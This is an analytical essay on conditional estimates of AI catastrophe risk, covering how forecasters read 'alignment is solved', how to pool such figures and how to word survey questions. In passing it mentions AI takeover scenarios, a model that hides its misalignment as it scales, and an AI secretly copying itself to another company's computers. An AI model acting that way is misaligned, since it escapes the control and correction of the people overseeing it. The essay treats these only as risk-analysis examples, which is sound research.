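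Christiano and the commenter disagree less than their breakdowns suggest. The commenter doubted that anything but takeover would ruin the future, because the world is robust and derailing it would take active effort. Christiano replied that the world is fairly robust against extinction but not against takeover or other failures, where nothing outside the system pushes events back on course. The commenter agreed, and also thought that many of their numbers were similar mostly because such numbers are uninformative.

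### Critch on obedient systems

Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher formerly at MIRI, thinks most of the danger comes after technical success. In *My May 2023 priorities for AI x-safety* (2023), he gives humanity about a 20% chance of surviving the next 50 years. He assigns 15% to 25% to extinction caused by a single out-of-control AI system that nobody can stop, and about 50% to extinction caused by interactions among many systems some years after people have "safe" AGI running. He calls a system "safe" if it obeys its creators and users.

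These percentages must be shares of all futures. If the 50% applied only to futures in which humanity survived the first danger, the two would total about 60%, well short of the 80% chance Critch gives of humanity not surviving. As shares of all futures, they leave between 5 and 15 points for other causes. So roughly five-eighths of the risk Critch sees comes from futures in which AI is obedient.

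Excluding the futures in which a single AI system kills everyone gives a residual risk. Between 75 and 85 futures remain, and the slow process ends humanity in 50 of them, or 59% to 67%. Adding the other causes raises the risk to about 75%. As with Christiano, this calculation assumes only that one kind of catastrophe does not happen. Critch does at least specify that technical success means intent alignment.

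Critch (2024) gave higher figures in *My theory of change for working in AI healthtech*. The Effective Altruism Forum version, *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech*, puts the chance of extinction from the initial development of AGI at about 35%. It adds "an additional 50% chance" that people gradually cede control of the Earth to AGI in a way that kills them. In this second scenario, industries would automate until they could sustain an economy without humans, and people would then die from pollution, resource depletion or armed conflict. Critch calls this industrial dehumanization and thinks it would happen with the consent of at least a small fraction of people.

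"Additional" could mean 50% of all futures, for a total risk of 85%, or 50% of the futures in which humanity survives AGI's arrival, for a total of 67.5%. Critch confirmed the first reading in a comment on *My theory of change for working in AI healthtech*. If a loss of control leads to extinction through industrial dehumanization, he counts it in the 35%, so the 50% includes only cases without a loss of control. The risk among the 65% of futures in which humanity survives AGI's arrival is then 50/65, or about 77%.

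The main dispute about these numbers is whether obedient systems could help their owners cooperate. A reader of the 2023 post suggested that people with safe AGI could ask it to solve bargaining problems between companies and countries. This would fail if the systems were bad at such problems, which the reader considered partly philosophical. Critch said he did not have a story of how humanity succeeds when asked for one. His best guess was that success would need a global regulatory framework or social norm covering all use of computing power.

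Critch's other conditional estimate is that humanity has less than a 10% chance of surviving the 50 years without a major international effort to regulate how AI is used. He calls the chance of an adequate effort small. If that chance is one in five, the chance of survival with such an effort must be above 60% for his overall estimate to be 20%. On these numbers, a funder would improve humanity's odds much more through regulation than through a method for making AI obedient.

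### Estimates that multiply a chain of failures

Some writers reach a total by asking what would have to go wrong in turn. A blogger reviewing Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book, which argues that superintelligent AI would kill everyone, lists five ways to escape that fate. Each estimate assumes that the earlier escapes have failed:

- Nobody builds superintelligent agents: 10%.
- Ordinary training produces aligned systems: 70%.
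- Researchers solve alignment by more sophisticated methods: 70%.
- People see a near miss and shut the technology down: 60%.
- The AI turns out to be unable to kill or disempower everyone: 20%.

The chance that all five fail is 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8, or about 2.6%. This is the risk from misaligned AI, and none of it remains once alignment succeeds. The reviewer separately gives about an 8% chance, across all futures, that people use AI to cause extinction or permanent disempowerment in other ways. By the reviewer's numbers, there is about an 82% chance that somebody builds aligned superintelligence. If such a catastrophe is equally likely with or without aligned superintelligence, the risk remaining after alignment is 8%. If it happens only in futures with aligned superintelligence, the remaining risk is nearly 10%.

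The final probability is sensitive to each link in the chain. As the reviewer notes, five links that each have a 90% chance of failure give a combined 59%, while five at 80% give about a third. The second 70% is especially doubtful, because if ordinary training has failed to produce aligned systems, that is evidence that the problem is hard and a reason to be less confident in the next method. Lowering that estimate to 40% doubles the result to 5.2%.

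Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, use the same kind of calculation for their four layers of protection. They compare it to four weighted coins. If the first lands heads, humanity survives, and if it lands tails, humanity has to toss the next. The probability of destruction is the product of four chances of failure:

P(destroyed) = P(technical barrier fails) × P(ban fails | technical barrier fails) × P(alignment fails | first two fail) × P(oversight fails | first three fail)

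The paper calculates total risk for several invented characters. A moderate optimist who gives each layer a 50% chance of working gets 6.25%. A strong optimist at 90% gets one in 10,000, and a pessimist at 10% gets about 66%. An "alignment fan" gives the four layers 10%, 20%, 50% and 40% in order, for a total of 21.6%. For someone who gives each layer between 5% and 25%, the paper mistakenly reports a range of roughly 24% to 81%; the lower figure should be about 32% (0.75⁴).

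The alignment fan's 50% is the chance that alignment succeeds if powerful AI already exists, though it is easy to misread as P(S). Since the first two layers both fail in 72% of futures, alignment saves humanity in 36% of all futures. The residual risk in those futures is zero by definition, whatever numbers the character picks.

Cappelen and colleagues are strict about survival but set a weak standard for AI's goals, which can be indifferent rather than good. Systems interested only in mathematics would qualify, as would systems that flew off into space. "Destroyed" covers extinction, a drastic fall in population lasting thousands of years, and a loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices, but not AI merely holding political control. Some takeovers therefore count as alignment successes in this model, while Christiano's first two rows would include them.

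Misuse has no layer of its own. The technical barrier has to rule out AI that terrorists could use to destroy humanity, as well as AI that goes rogue. If that barrier fails, the alignment layer also fails for any system that would destroy humanity on a terrorist's orders, because the system's goals don't prevent it from doing so. Alternatively, a footnote in the paper allows counting some misuse as destruction by something other than AI. Either way, nobody can tell from the alignment fan's numbers how great the danger from obedient AI is.

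A published reply disputes how hard the alignment layer is. Svarc, in *Defending Alignment*, restates it as an explicit conditional: if people build extremely powerful AI systems, those systems don't destroy humanity, because doing so doesn't promote their goals. Cappelen and colleagues raise four challenges to this claim, and Svarc rejects them all:

- Companies will build AI that serves some people at the expense of others. But nation-states do this too, and conflict alone doesn't show that they will destroy humanity. One would need a mechanism, such as nuclear weapons and the psychology of whoever controls them.
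- Power helps with almost any goal, so AI will seek it. A parent also needs some power to look after children, but that doesn't make endless power worth any cost. The challenge needs the much stronger premise that destructive power-seeking would be the best plan for a wide range of goals.
- Current alignment methods are uninspiring. The evidence for this includes a collection of failures of which about half are older than the method under attack, and a paper whose authors warn that they designed many of their examples to fail.
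- Developers won't settle for indifferent AI, because it isn't useful. Svarc accepts this, but thinks they have a much stronger incentive to avoid AI that wants to destroy humanity.

These replies show gaps in the case for pessimism, but they don't show that alignment is likely. Svarc asks whether the challenges make great confidence in alignment unreasonable, and doesn't offer a probability of his own. If the alignment fan became that confident, raising P(S) from 50% to 90%, the total risk would fall from 21.6% to 4.3%. The residual risk would stay at zero, because the dispute is about P(S). Svarc's first reply raises a different question for someone who worries about misuse, because nuclear weapons in the hands of an aggressive leader are a mechanism that also works with obedient AI.

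### Conditions about difficulty and effort

Several newer estimates assume something about how difficult alignment is or how hard people try to solve it, which is easy to mistake for assuming that alignment is solved. Others are unconditional. For example, Transformer reports that Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, puts the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25%.

An essay posted on the Effective Altruism Forum around the end of 2025 considers a world where aligning superintelligence is only as hard as building a steam engine. It replies to Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, who thinks developers would be up to the challenge in such a world, and describes how they could still fail. The first steam-powered vehicle, built in 1769, had no brakes because earlier steam engines powered pumps, which didn't need them, and its inventor allegedly drove it into a wall. Similarly,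 a developer might align one model, scale up, and find that the methods no longer work on a system able to hide the fact. A developer might also know how to align a system but skip the work to beat a competitor.

The essay's 10% is an off-the-cuff estimate of the chance of extinction driven by misalignment if alignment is easy and the methods that work on weaker systems also work on superintelligence. People sometimes overlook the second condition. Since the methods work in this scenario, most of the danger must come from people not using them, which is the "method known" reading or something close to it. If the condition were "all powerful systems aligned", the author would have to answer zero. The 10% also leaves out misuse and war, so the author's full residual risk would be higher if those add anything.

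David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, has given a risk estimate that does not assume alignment will be solved. According to Transformer, in January 2026 he lowered his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, "even assuming no further progress is made ...". He finds current models more aligned than he expected and is optimistic about using weaker AI systems to oversee stronger ones.

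The 5% to 8% is therefore the risk if alignment research stops where it is. It is a residual risk only for someone who thinks existing methods already solve alignment. It isn't clear whether the older figure had the same condition. If it didn't, the two figures don't show how a single estimate changed. If Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung are right that alignment can increase misuse, the risk after a solution could also be higher than the new figure. Kokotajlo's 93% had a similar condition, except that only one community stopped work.

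Transformer described Ryan Greenblatt's 7% as existential risk from misalignment, but the figure is his estimate of the chance of AI takeover under one of several plans. In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, Greenblatt (2025) estimates that chance for different amounts of support for safety work. It is 7% under Plan A, which has the most political will, and 75% under Plan E, where almost nobody makes a dedicated effort. Under Plan D, a small team inside a company has a limited share of the company's computing power and tries to get enough research out of AI systems to hand over to them with some prospect of safety.

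The 7% includes cases where the effort fails, and it covers only takeover, so it leaves out a dictatorship run with obedient AI. If all powerful systems were aligned, the remaining risk would exclude those failures but include the dictatorship, so it could be higher or lower than 7%. The plans are more useful for showing how much Greenblatt thinks effort matters. Transformer quotes him as saying that risk is "very elastic to how much people try".

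Christiano has also estimated the risk if no effort went into safety. He put the probability of takeover by AI systems that humans build at about 50%, compared with 15% in his breakdown, and at 80% to 90% eventually if the neglect continued indefinitely. But he doubted that "no effort" was a fully coherent idea, since companies have to make their products behave and that work is hard to separate from safety work.

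Another participant in that discussion gave a probability of at least 95% for disaster if governance is "non-existent or mostly ineffective", and explained that this includes cases where people try measures that turn out to be insufficient for the danger. If "insufficient" means not enough to prevent disaster, the condition includes a bad outcome almost by definition, just as "alignment is solved" can include a good one, and the remaining 5% is for luck. Their probability that measures will be sufficient would be more informative, but they were reluctant to give one.

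### The figures side by side

In this table, a number marked "calculated" comes from arithmetic on the person's estimates and is not something the person published.

| Person | Date | Condition as worded | Likely reading | Number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano | 2023 | None; the calculation assumes no takeover | Any escape from takeover, by alignment, oversight or luck | 31% irreversibly bad future (calculated) |
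| Christiano | 2023 | None; the calculation assumes no takeover by systems humans build | The same, for the first systems only | 36% irreversibly bad future (calculated) |
| Commenter on Christiano's figures | 2023 | "Solve alignment" comes before "take over the world" | All powerful systems aligned | 10%, without the unknown third (calculated) |
| Critch | 2023 | After "individually 'safe' AGI systems" are running | Systems obey their creators and users | About 50% extinction, as a share of all futures |
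| Critch | 2024 | No "loss of control event" | People keep control at first, then cede it | 50% extinction as a share of all futures; 77% given the condition (calculated) |
| Cappelen and colleagues | 2025 | AI systems' "goals prevent them from" destroying humanity | Good outcome built in, as far as survival goes | 0%, by definition |
| Greenblatt | October 2025 | Plan A, with political will and investment in safety | Great effort, which may fail | 7% takeover |
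| Author of the steam engine essay | About December 2025 | "Alignment is easy and alignment generalizes" | Method known, but developers may skip it | 10% extinction from misalignment |
| Dalrymple, as reported by Transformer | January 2026 | "No further progress is made on alignment" | Existing methods only | 5% to 8% extinction |
| Reviewer of Yudkowsky and Soares | January 2026 | None for the 8%; the calculation assumes aligned superintelligence | All powerful systems aligned | About 8% to 10% extinction or disempowerment by other routes (calculated) |

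## Comparing and pooling the numbers

The figures in the table above run from 0% to 77%. That spread doesn't measure how much the people disagree, because they were estimating different things. Before comparing any two such figures, a reader should check that four things match:

- Reading: what state of the world each person took "solved" to describe.
- Sense: whether each person treated the condition as learned or stipulated.
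- Outcome: extinction, existential catastrophe, takeover or something milder.
- Time limits: usually there are two, one for the solution and one for the catastrophe. "Solved by 2040" and "solved at some point" describe different worlds, even if both questions ask about a catastrophe by 2100.

Forecasts of different outcomes can still be compared to some extent. Extinction is one kind of existential catastrophe, so it can't be the more likely of the two. Someone who gives 5% for extinction and someone who gives 20% for existential catastrophe could have the same beliefs, but if the figures were swapped and everything else matched, they would disagree. The same is true of forecasts with different deadlines, because an earlier deadline can only lower the probability or leave it unchanged. Different conditions are a bigger problem, because changing the condition can move the probability in either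 direction.

### One forecaster, two answers

All the forecasters in the examples that follow are invented. The first, Vera, divides 100 equally likely futures like this:

| State of the world | Futures | Risk | Catastrophes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every powerful system is aligned | 40 | 5% | 2 |
| Somebody knows a method, but not every powerful system is aligned | 20 | 50% | 10 |
| Nobody knows a method | 40 | 40% | 16 |
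| All futures | 100 | 28% | 28 |

She doesn't expect anyone to get aligned systems by luck, so every case in the first row also counts as "method known". She puts the highest risk in the second row because she thinks a published method would make developers bolder, including those who don't use it.

If Vera takes "solved" to mean that all powerful systems are aligned, her residual risk is 2/40, or 5%. If she takes it to mean that somebody has a method, it is 12/60, or 20%. The share of the total risk that falls in "solved" futures changes even more, from 2/28 (7%) to 12/28 (43%). A journalist could therefore use the same beliefs to report that either 93% or 57% of the risk lies in futures where alignment is unsolved.

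Her 20% also depends on how she divides the "method known" futures between the first two rows. *A Bayesian Aggregation Paradox*, a post about summarising evidence, and the discussion below it explain that a probability involving a merged category depends on how likely its parts are relative to each other. Suppose Vera reads that companies are cutting their safety teams and moves ten futures from the first row to the second, without changing her estimate of the risk in any row. Her answer on the broad reading rises from 20% to 27.5%, while her answer on the narrow reading stays at 5%.

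### False disagreement and false agreement

Vera and another person with exactly the same beliefs might give different answers, one 5% and the other 20%. Their views about AI would not explain the difference.

Tomas agrees with Vera about everything except the first row, where he puts the risk at 20% because he expects dictators to use obedient systems. If he reads the question narrowly and she reads it broadly, both answer 20%. If both read it narrowly, he answers 20% and she answers 5%. If both read it broadly, he answers 30% and she answers 20%.

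People who agree by accident may also react differently to the same news. A commenter on the aggregation post imagines two observers who both doubt that a student will go to Harvard. One thinks Harvard will reject the student, and the other expects someone so keen on science to choose a more technical university. When the student does very well in a maths contest, the first observer raises the probability and the second lowers it. Similarly, if governments forced every developer to use a known alignment method, Vera's 20% should fall, because most of it comes from developers who don't use one. Tomas's 20% is already conditional on every system being aligned, so it need not change.

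In a survey, a small change in how people read the question can have a large effect on the median. Here are the results if 11 people share all of Vera's beliefs but read the question differently:

| Narrow readers | Broad readers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 4 | 5% | 10.5% |
| 6 | 5 | 5% | 11.8% |
| 5 | 6 | 20% | 13.2% |
| 4 | 7 | 20% | 14.5% |

Between the second and third rows, one person switches to the other reading and the median quadruples. If that happened between two rounds of a yearly survey, the headline would be that experts had become far more worried. Real respondents differ in their beliefs, which would usually make the jump smaller. The mean changes less, but none of these people would answer 12% on either reading.

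Surveys with matching questions can still differ in who answered and how. Clarke, Carlier and Schuett also asked their respondents for the total probability of an existential catastrophe due to AI, including misuse, and the median was 10%. Bensinger's median for misalignment alone was higher, at 30%, because the two surveys had different respondents, with many more MIRI staff in Bensinger's. Bensinger also pointed out that the other survey offered a list of answers, with 14 options below 10% and only two above 90%, which may have made low answers seem more normal.

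### Pooling people who share a reading

Even when everyone answers the same question, there is more than one way to combine their answers. Ines and Karl agree on the reading, the outcome and the dates, and both treat the condition as learned:

| | Ines | Karl | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment is solved, P(S) | 90% | 10% | 50% |
| Catastrophe if it is solved, P(D \| S) | 5% | 45% | 25% |
| Solution and catastrophe, P(D and S) | 4.5% | 4.5% | 4.5% |
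| Catastrophe if it isn't solved, P(D \| not S) | 40% | 60% | 50% |
| Catastrophe, P(D) | 8.5% | 58.5% | 33.5% |

The obvious method is to average their residual risks, which gives 25%. The alternative is to average the probabilities of whole outcomes first and then apply the definition of conditional probability, which gives 4.5/50, or 9%. With equal weights, the second method amounts to:

pooled P(D | S) = [P₁(S) × P₁(D | S) + P₂(S) × P₂(D | S)] / [P₁(S) + P₂(S)]

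So it weights each person's residual risk by the probability that person gave to a solution. Ines gets nine times as much weight as Karl, which puts the result close to her 5%.

Statisticians have known about this discrepancy for decades, and *Combining Probability Distributions* (Genest and Zidek, 1986) reviews the early work. Leitgeb's *Imaging all the People* gives a small example. A fruit basket holds an apple and a banana, just a pear, or just an apple. One person gives these possibilities probabilities of 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6, and another gives each of them 1/3. Then they learn that there is no banana. If they update first and then average, the chance of an apple is 35%. If they average first and then update, it is 1/3, or about 33%.

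The 25% is a measure of opinion, the average of what Ines and Karl would believe the day after they both heard that alignment had been solved. The 9% is appropriate for someone who thinks today that Ines and Karl are equally likely to have the right picture of the world. After hearing of a solution, this person should trust Ines much more than Karl, because she expected one and Karl thought one unlikely.

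Only the 9% is consistent with the other averages. The same method gives a pooled risk of 58% for futures without a solution, and 0.09 × 0.5 + 0.58 × 0.5 gives the correct average total of 33.5%. Putting the plain averages of 25% and 50% into the same formula gives 37.5%, which is wrong. Multiplying a pooled residual risk by a pooled P(S) therefore works only if the probabilities of whole outcomes are averaged first. This requires each respondent's answers to both questions, which a survey that publishes only its averages doesn't supply.

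A fair objection to the 9% is that Karl may be a poor judge of technical research but an excellent judge of coups. If so, a surprise solution is no reason to give his views on dictators only a tenth of the weight. Geometric pooling avoids this problem. It takes the geometric mean of the two people's probabilities for each complete outcome (here the four combinations of solved or not and catastrophe or not), then rescales the results to add up to 100%. The pooled residual risk for Ines and Karl is about 17%, whether they pool before or after learning of the solution.

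Rules for which the order makes no difference are called externally Bayesian, and Genest, McConway and Schervish (1986) derive their general form in *Characterization of Externally Bayesian Pooling Operators*. Geometric pooling has its own drawback, because the result depends on how finely one divides the outcomes. Pooling Ines's and Karl's total risks directly, as catastrophe or no catastrophe, gives 27%. Pooling the four combinations and adding the two with a catastrophe gives 35%.

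Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, argue that the right rule depends on the purpose of pooling and on what the people know. They think the ordinary average is justifiable as a fair representation of everyone's opinion, but not as the best use of the evidence. Geometric pooling suits people who have the same information and interpret it differently. Dietrich and List prefer to multiply the probabilities and rescale when each person has separate, private information. For example, if several climate experts each reach 90% from evidence the others haven't seen, the group should end up above 90%.

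Multiplying forecasters' odds would be a bad way to pool estimates of AI risk. If two forecasters each put the residual risk at 20%, multiplying their odds gives a pooled risk of about 6%. This assumes that each started from 50% and came down because of separate evidence. In practice they have probably read the same essays, which multiplying would count twice.

Stipulated conditions are easier to pool. In a second version of Leitgeb's example, the two people learn that somebody who likes bananas has removed any banana from the basket. This turns "an apple and a banana" into "an apple" instead of ruling it out, and the chance of an apple is 1/2 whether they average their probabilities before or after updating them. Leitgeb shows that the order never matters if people share their assumptions about what the change would do and differ only about how things stood before it. So if two people agree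 on how much risk would remain after a solution in a careful world and in a careless one, but not on which world they live in, they can average their stipulated answers. If they also disagree about those risks, as many forecasters do, the order can matter again.

### Turning a share of catastrophes into a risk

Some questions ask people to assume that a catastrophe has happened and to say what led to it. If the question is whether alignment had been solved beforehand, the answer is P(S | D), the inverse of the residual risk. Bayes' rule converts one into the other:

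P(D | S) = P(S | D) × P(D) / P(S)

The forecaster from the first section expects 24 catastrophes in 100 futures, six of them after alignment is solved, so her P(S | D) is 25%. Her P(S) is 40%, and the formula returns her residual risk of 15%. A reader who knew the 25% and the 24% but not her P(S) could not get there, because the same two answers are compatible with very different residual risks:

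| Chance that alignment is solved | Residual risk |
|---|---|
| 10% | 60% |
| 20% | 30% |
| 40% | 15% |
| 60% | 10% |
| 90% | 7% |

The less likely a solution is, the more dangerous solved futures must be to produce six catastrophes. So even if only a small share of catastrophes happen in solved futures, those futures aren't necessarily safe. A large share doesn't imply that solving alignment is useless either. On the broad reading, 43% of the catastrophes Vera expects happen after somebody has found a method, yet she still thinks worlds with a method are half as dangerous as those without one.

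A reader who knows P(S | D) and P(S) but not the total risk can divide the first by the second to get the ratio of residual risk to total risk. For the forecaster, 25% divided by 40% is 0.625, so a solution would cut her estimate of the risk by three-eighths.

Most divisions of causes don't give P(S | D) either, because they separate takeover from war and misuse rather than solved futures from unsolved ones. The forecaster blames 42% of catastrophes on something other than takeover. Using that figure as P(S | D) in Bayes' rule, instead of 25%, gives a residual risk of 25%, ten percentage points too high. The calculation wrongly includes six non-takeover catastrophes in futures where nobody solved alignment, and it leaves out two takeovers in futures where somebody did.

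### What a reader can still work out

When the reading is unknown, it is more honest to give a range than a single figure. Suppose Vera reports only a 60% chance that a method is found, a 20% risk of catastrophe if it is, and a 40% chance that every powerful system is aligned. Out of 100 futures, 60 have a method, and 12 of those end in catastrophe. Her residual risk on the narrow reading, the risk if every system is aligned, is 0% if all 12 catastrophes fall among the 20 futures with a method but some misaligned systems, and 30% if they all fall among the 40 with none. If she had instead expected every system to be aligned in 55 of the 60, the range would be 13% to 22%. Converting a figure from one reading to another works well only when the two readings cover nearly the same futures.

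A similar calculation puts bounds on the residual risk when a person gives only a total risk and a P(S). With a total of 28% and a 90% chance of a solution, the residual risk must be between 20% and 31%, because futures without a solution can contribute at most 10 percentage points to the total. With a 60% chance of a solution, it could be anywhere from 0% to 47%.

The total-probability identity can also show that somebody has switched readings between questions. Vera might give alignment a 60% chance of being solved (thinking of a method), then put the risk at 5% if it is solved (thinking of aligned systems) and 40% if it isn't. Those answers imply a total risk of 19%, but she puts the total at 28%. The missing nine points come from futures in which somebody has a method but not every system is aligned. The check can't show which answer is out of line, but the survey's organisers could ask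 her. Passing the check wouldn't show which reading she used, because she would be consistent on either one if she kept to it. The check also works only on one person's answers, not on a group's medians.

If respondents have said how they interpret "if alignment is solved", the organisers can report results separately for each interpretation. Some of the gap between these results may still come from respondents' beliefs and not the wording, because people who fear careless developers are probably more likely to imagine that a method exists but nobody uses it. Separate results are also better when groups of respondents are known to disagree. In the study by McCaslin and colleagues, the implied risk of extinction with an aligned AGI was about 10% for the experts and 0.28% for the superforecasters. The average of the two is about 5%, which represents neither group.

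### Aird's database and the case for rough pooling

In 2020 Michael Aird, then a researcher at Convergence Analysis, published a spreadsheet of every estimate of existential risk he could find, with a separate sheet for conditional estimates. The spreadsheet builds on an earlier collection from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge. In *Database of existential risk estimates* (Aird, 2020), he explains that many people, himself included, had made big decisions while relying on a few numbers, especially those from an informal survey at a 2008 conference that apparently had only 13 participants. He hoped that a wide range of estimates would stop readers from anchoring on any one of them.

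Aird warns on the spreadsheet's front page that it is often hard to tell what someone was estimating or "what other conditions are perhaps being assumed". He adds that most estimates within a category are for different outcomes or time limits, and that the estimators had often seen each other's numbers.

The AI rows in Aird (2020), a May 2020 copy of the spreadsheet, support his warning. Three of them give 5%, but for different outcomes: extinction by 2100 from superintelligent AI, an "extremely bad" long-run effect of machine intelligence with no date given, and an existential catastrophe from AI that works against humans. Christiano's 10% is the amount by which a failure to align AI reduces the expected value of the future, not the probability of an event. Several rows cover only unaligned AI, so they leave out most of what the residual risk is meant to include.

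The sheet of conditional estimates needs the same care. Aird added to it the scenario shares from the survey by Clarke, Carlier and Schuett, which are estimates of how likely each scenario is to have been the cause, given that an AI catastrophe has occurred. A reader could easily mistake them for the probability of a catastrophe given each scenario.

The May 2020 copy also includes an average of eight estimates of total risk from all causes, each rescaled to 100 years. The mean is 18.2%, and it isn't clear who calculated it. The method assumes that the risk is the same every year, so a probability p over n years becomes 1 − (1 − p)^(100/n) over 100 years. For example, the philosopher John Leslie's 30% over five centuries becomes 6.9% over one. A constant yearly risk is a poor assumption for AI, because much of the danger would probably arrive with the first very capable systems.

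The estimates also cover different outcomes, which rescaling doesn't correct. The astronomer Martin Rees's 50% is for the end of our present civilisation, while Metaculus's 1% is for the death of every human. Without Rees's estimate, the mean falls to 13.5%.

Aird defends collecting such numbers because they are probably better than nothing, and better than words like "plausible", perhaps by a very large margin. One commenter on his post argued that unconditional estimates don't directly help anyone decide what to do. Aird agreed that the most useful estimates would compare a world with more effort to a world with less, but said he would still act differently if AI seemed 100 times as dangerous as engineered pandemics than if the reverse seemed true. He also conceded that the database draws attention to the numbers and away from their exact wording.

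Research on forecasting gives rough pooling some support. Clemen (1989), in *Combining forecasts*, reviewed a large literature and concluded that combining forecasts can substantially improve accuracy, and that simple methods often work reasonably well compared with complicated ones. According to *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation*, a plain weighted average frequently beats more sophisticated rules, which tend to fit past data too closely. Clemen and Winkler (1999), in *Combining probability distributions from experts in risk analysis*, think no single process is best in all circumstances, and describe the ideal result as a summary of current expert opinion.

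This evidence supports averaging forecasts of the same thing. Averaging helps because people's errors tend to offset each other, but differences in how they read the question don't. If half of a survey's respondents read "solved" narrowly and half broadly, a larger sample of people like Vera would bring the mean closer to 12.5%, which is wrong under both readings. CSER's *Key concepts*, a guide to both collections, advises against combining estimates without carefully reviewing how they might interact.

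A rough pool can still be good enough for some decisions. Vera's answers of 5% and 20% both put the residual risk well above one in a thousand. A funder who would pay for defences against misuse at either figure doesn't need to know which reading she had in mind, but one who would pay only above 10% has to ask her.

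## Writing and testing a question that fixes the condition

If the question had defined "solved", nobody would need to ask Vera which reading she had in mind. Research on government surveys suggests that defining terms changes answers, even for terms much plainer than "alignment".

Conrad and Schober's *How Interviewers' Conversational Flexibility Affects the Accuracy of Survey Data* describes a laboratory experiment from the 1990s with 43 telephone interviews. Respondents answered 12 questions from government surveys about fictional people and homes, using floor plans, receipts and short texts, so the researchers knew the correct answers. Half of the cases were clear, such as a room with a toilet and a sink, which is a half bathroom. The other half were doubtful, such as a room with only one fixture, which the official definition doesn't count. In clear cases, about 97% of answers were correct,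 whether or not the interviewer could explain the definition. In doubtful cases, 28% were correct when interviewers could only repeat the question or prompt neutrally, and 87% when they could explain the definition.

The explanations raised the median interview length from 3.4 to 11.5 minutes. Although the researchers had encouraged respondents to ask for help, respondents asked in only 39% of the doubtful cases, and interviewers offered help unasked in another 51%. Survey designers therefore shouldn't rely on people to notice that they need a definition.

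People also misunderstand questions about their own lives. In *Clarifying Question Meaning in a Household Telephone Survey* (Conrad and Schober, 2000), interviewers phoned 227 people twice and asked the same ten questions about housing and purchases each time. In the second call, interviewers could explain terms to 109 of them. This group changed their answers more often than the people who heard the standard script twice, and the purchases they listed fitted the official definitions better.

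Those questions had official definitions and true answers. Nobody can check a probability of catastrophe in the same way, so this evidence supports the claim that explanations make people's interpretations of a question more similar, but not that they improve forecasts.

### The steps in order

1. Choose the reading that the decision needs. A funder of alignment research should ask about "method known", because a grant can produce a method but can't make anyone use it. A leading company deciding what to spend on applying a method needs "method applied by the leader". A government planning defences against misuse and coups needs "all powerful systems aligned", which sets aside takeover by misaligned systems.
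2. State who has the method, who uses it, on which systems, whose intentions those systems follow, and by what date.
3. Make clear whether the condition is learned ("Suppose you learn that...") or stipulated ("Suppose somebody hands every developer a method on this date, and everything before then happens as you expect").
4. Ask for P(D) on an early page. Later, ask for P(S), P(D | S) and P(D | not S) together, with the same catastrophe and dates.
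5. Work out the total risk that those three answers imply, and show the respondent any gap between it and their P(D). Let them decide which answer to change.
6. Ask, "In one line, what did you take 'solved' to mean?"
7. Test the wording before sending it out.

Step 5 is the check that exposed Vera's switch between readings. It is exact only for a learned condition. In the careful-world example, a respondent who makes no mistake gives stipulated answers that imply a total of 28%, while the true total is 29%. A designer who needs the stipulated figure should also ask for the learned one.

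All four questions should assume that powerful AI exists, so that "not solved" doesn't include futures without it.

The one-line question should come after respondents have given their numbers, so that it doesn't influence them, and it should be open-ended rather than multiple-choice. Tom Smith, of the National Opinion Research Center, reports that people defined "confidence" in four ways, including trust, capability and attention to the common good. A designer who had thought of only two of these would have left out the others from a list of options. If the survey already defines "solved", the answers show who missed or ignored the definition.

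### Three model questions

Decision analysts check a definition with the clairvoyance test. They imagine someone who knows every fact about the future but refuses to make judgement calls. If she could apply the definition without asking what the writer meant, it passes. "Alignment is solved by 2050" fails because she would have to ask which systems count and how well they must behave. She also knows only what will happen, not what would have happened otherwise.

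The three drafts below share one premise, "Assume that powerful AI exists on 1 January 2050 and that no catastrophe has happened by then", and three definitions:

- Powerful AI: a system that can do nearly every job done at a computer at least as well as a skilled professional.
- Aligned: the system never knowingly acts in a way flagrantly contrary to the intentions of the people it answers to.
- Catastrophe: more than half of humanity dies within five years, or a single group of people or AI systems seizes control of every national government.

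"Flagrantly" comes from Carlsmith, who uses it to describe the kind of takeover people should want to avoid. The clairvoyant would still ask what counts as flagrant, so the designer should add examples. An AI secretly copying itself to another company's computers would count, but an AI inventing a quotation would not. The definition of catastrophe excludes a slow loss of human influence, so a designer who worries about that would have to widen it. The premise excludes catastrophes before 2050, which need a separate question.

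**Method known.** "Suppose you learn that by 1 January 2050 someone will have a method for aligning powerful AI, whether or not anyone uses it. What is the probability of a catastrophe between then and 2100?"

This draft fails the test because, if nobody ever uses the method, nothing in the future will show whether it would have worked. The designer could require that somebody "has used it on at least ten powerful systems, all of which stay aligned for as long as they run". The revised draft still doesn't specify whether the method is secret, what it costs, whether it works on more capable systems or who else adopts it. The designer should leave these unspecified because they are uncertainties about the world that the funder wants respondents to weigh.

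**Method applied by the leader.** "Suppose you learn that on 1 January 2050 the developer of the most capable AI system has applied such a method to all its powerful systems, and that all of them are aligned with that developer. What is the probability of a catastrophe between then and 2100?"

The clairvoyant needs a named test of capability and a rule for ties. The draft also covers only a single day. In February the leading developer might drop the method to go faster, or a less careful rival might overtake it. Adding "and every later leader does the same until 2100" would prevent this but would make the condition much stronger. The draft also doesn't specify the leader's own aims. Misuse by the leader's customers is less of a danger than it would be if the systems were aligned with those customers, because a system aligned with its developer would refuse whatever the developer had forbidden.

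**All powerful systems aligned.** "Suppose you learn that every powerful AI system that exists on 1 January 2050, or is built between then and 2100, is aligned with whoever operates it. What is the probability of a catastrophe between 2050 and 2100?"

The clairvoyant can settle this draft even for secret military systems, once she has the examples of flagrant behaviour. War and seizure of power remain possible under it. Misuse does too, because a thief who steals a system becomes its operator. The draft also doesn't specify how the systems came to be aligned, which affects the remaining risk. Replacing "whoever operates it" with "the interests of humanity" would rule out most misuse, but someone would then have to define those interests.

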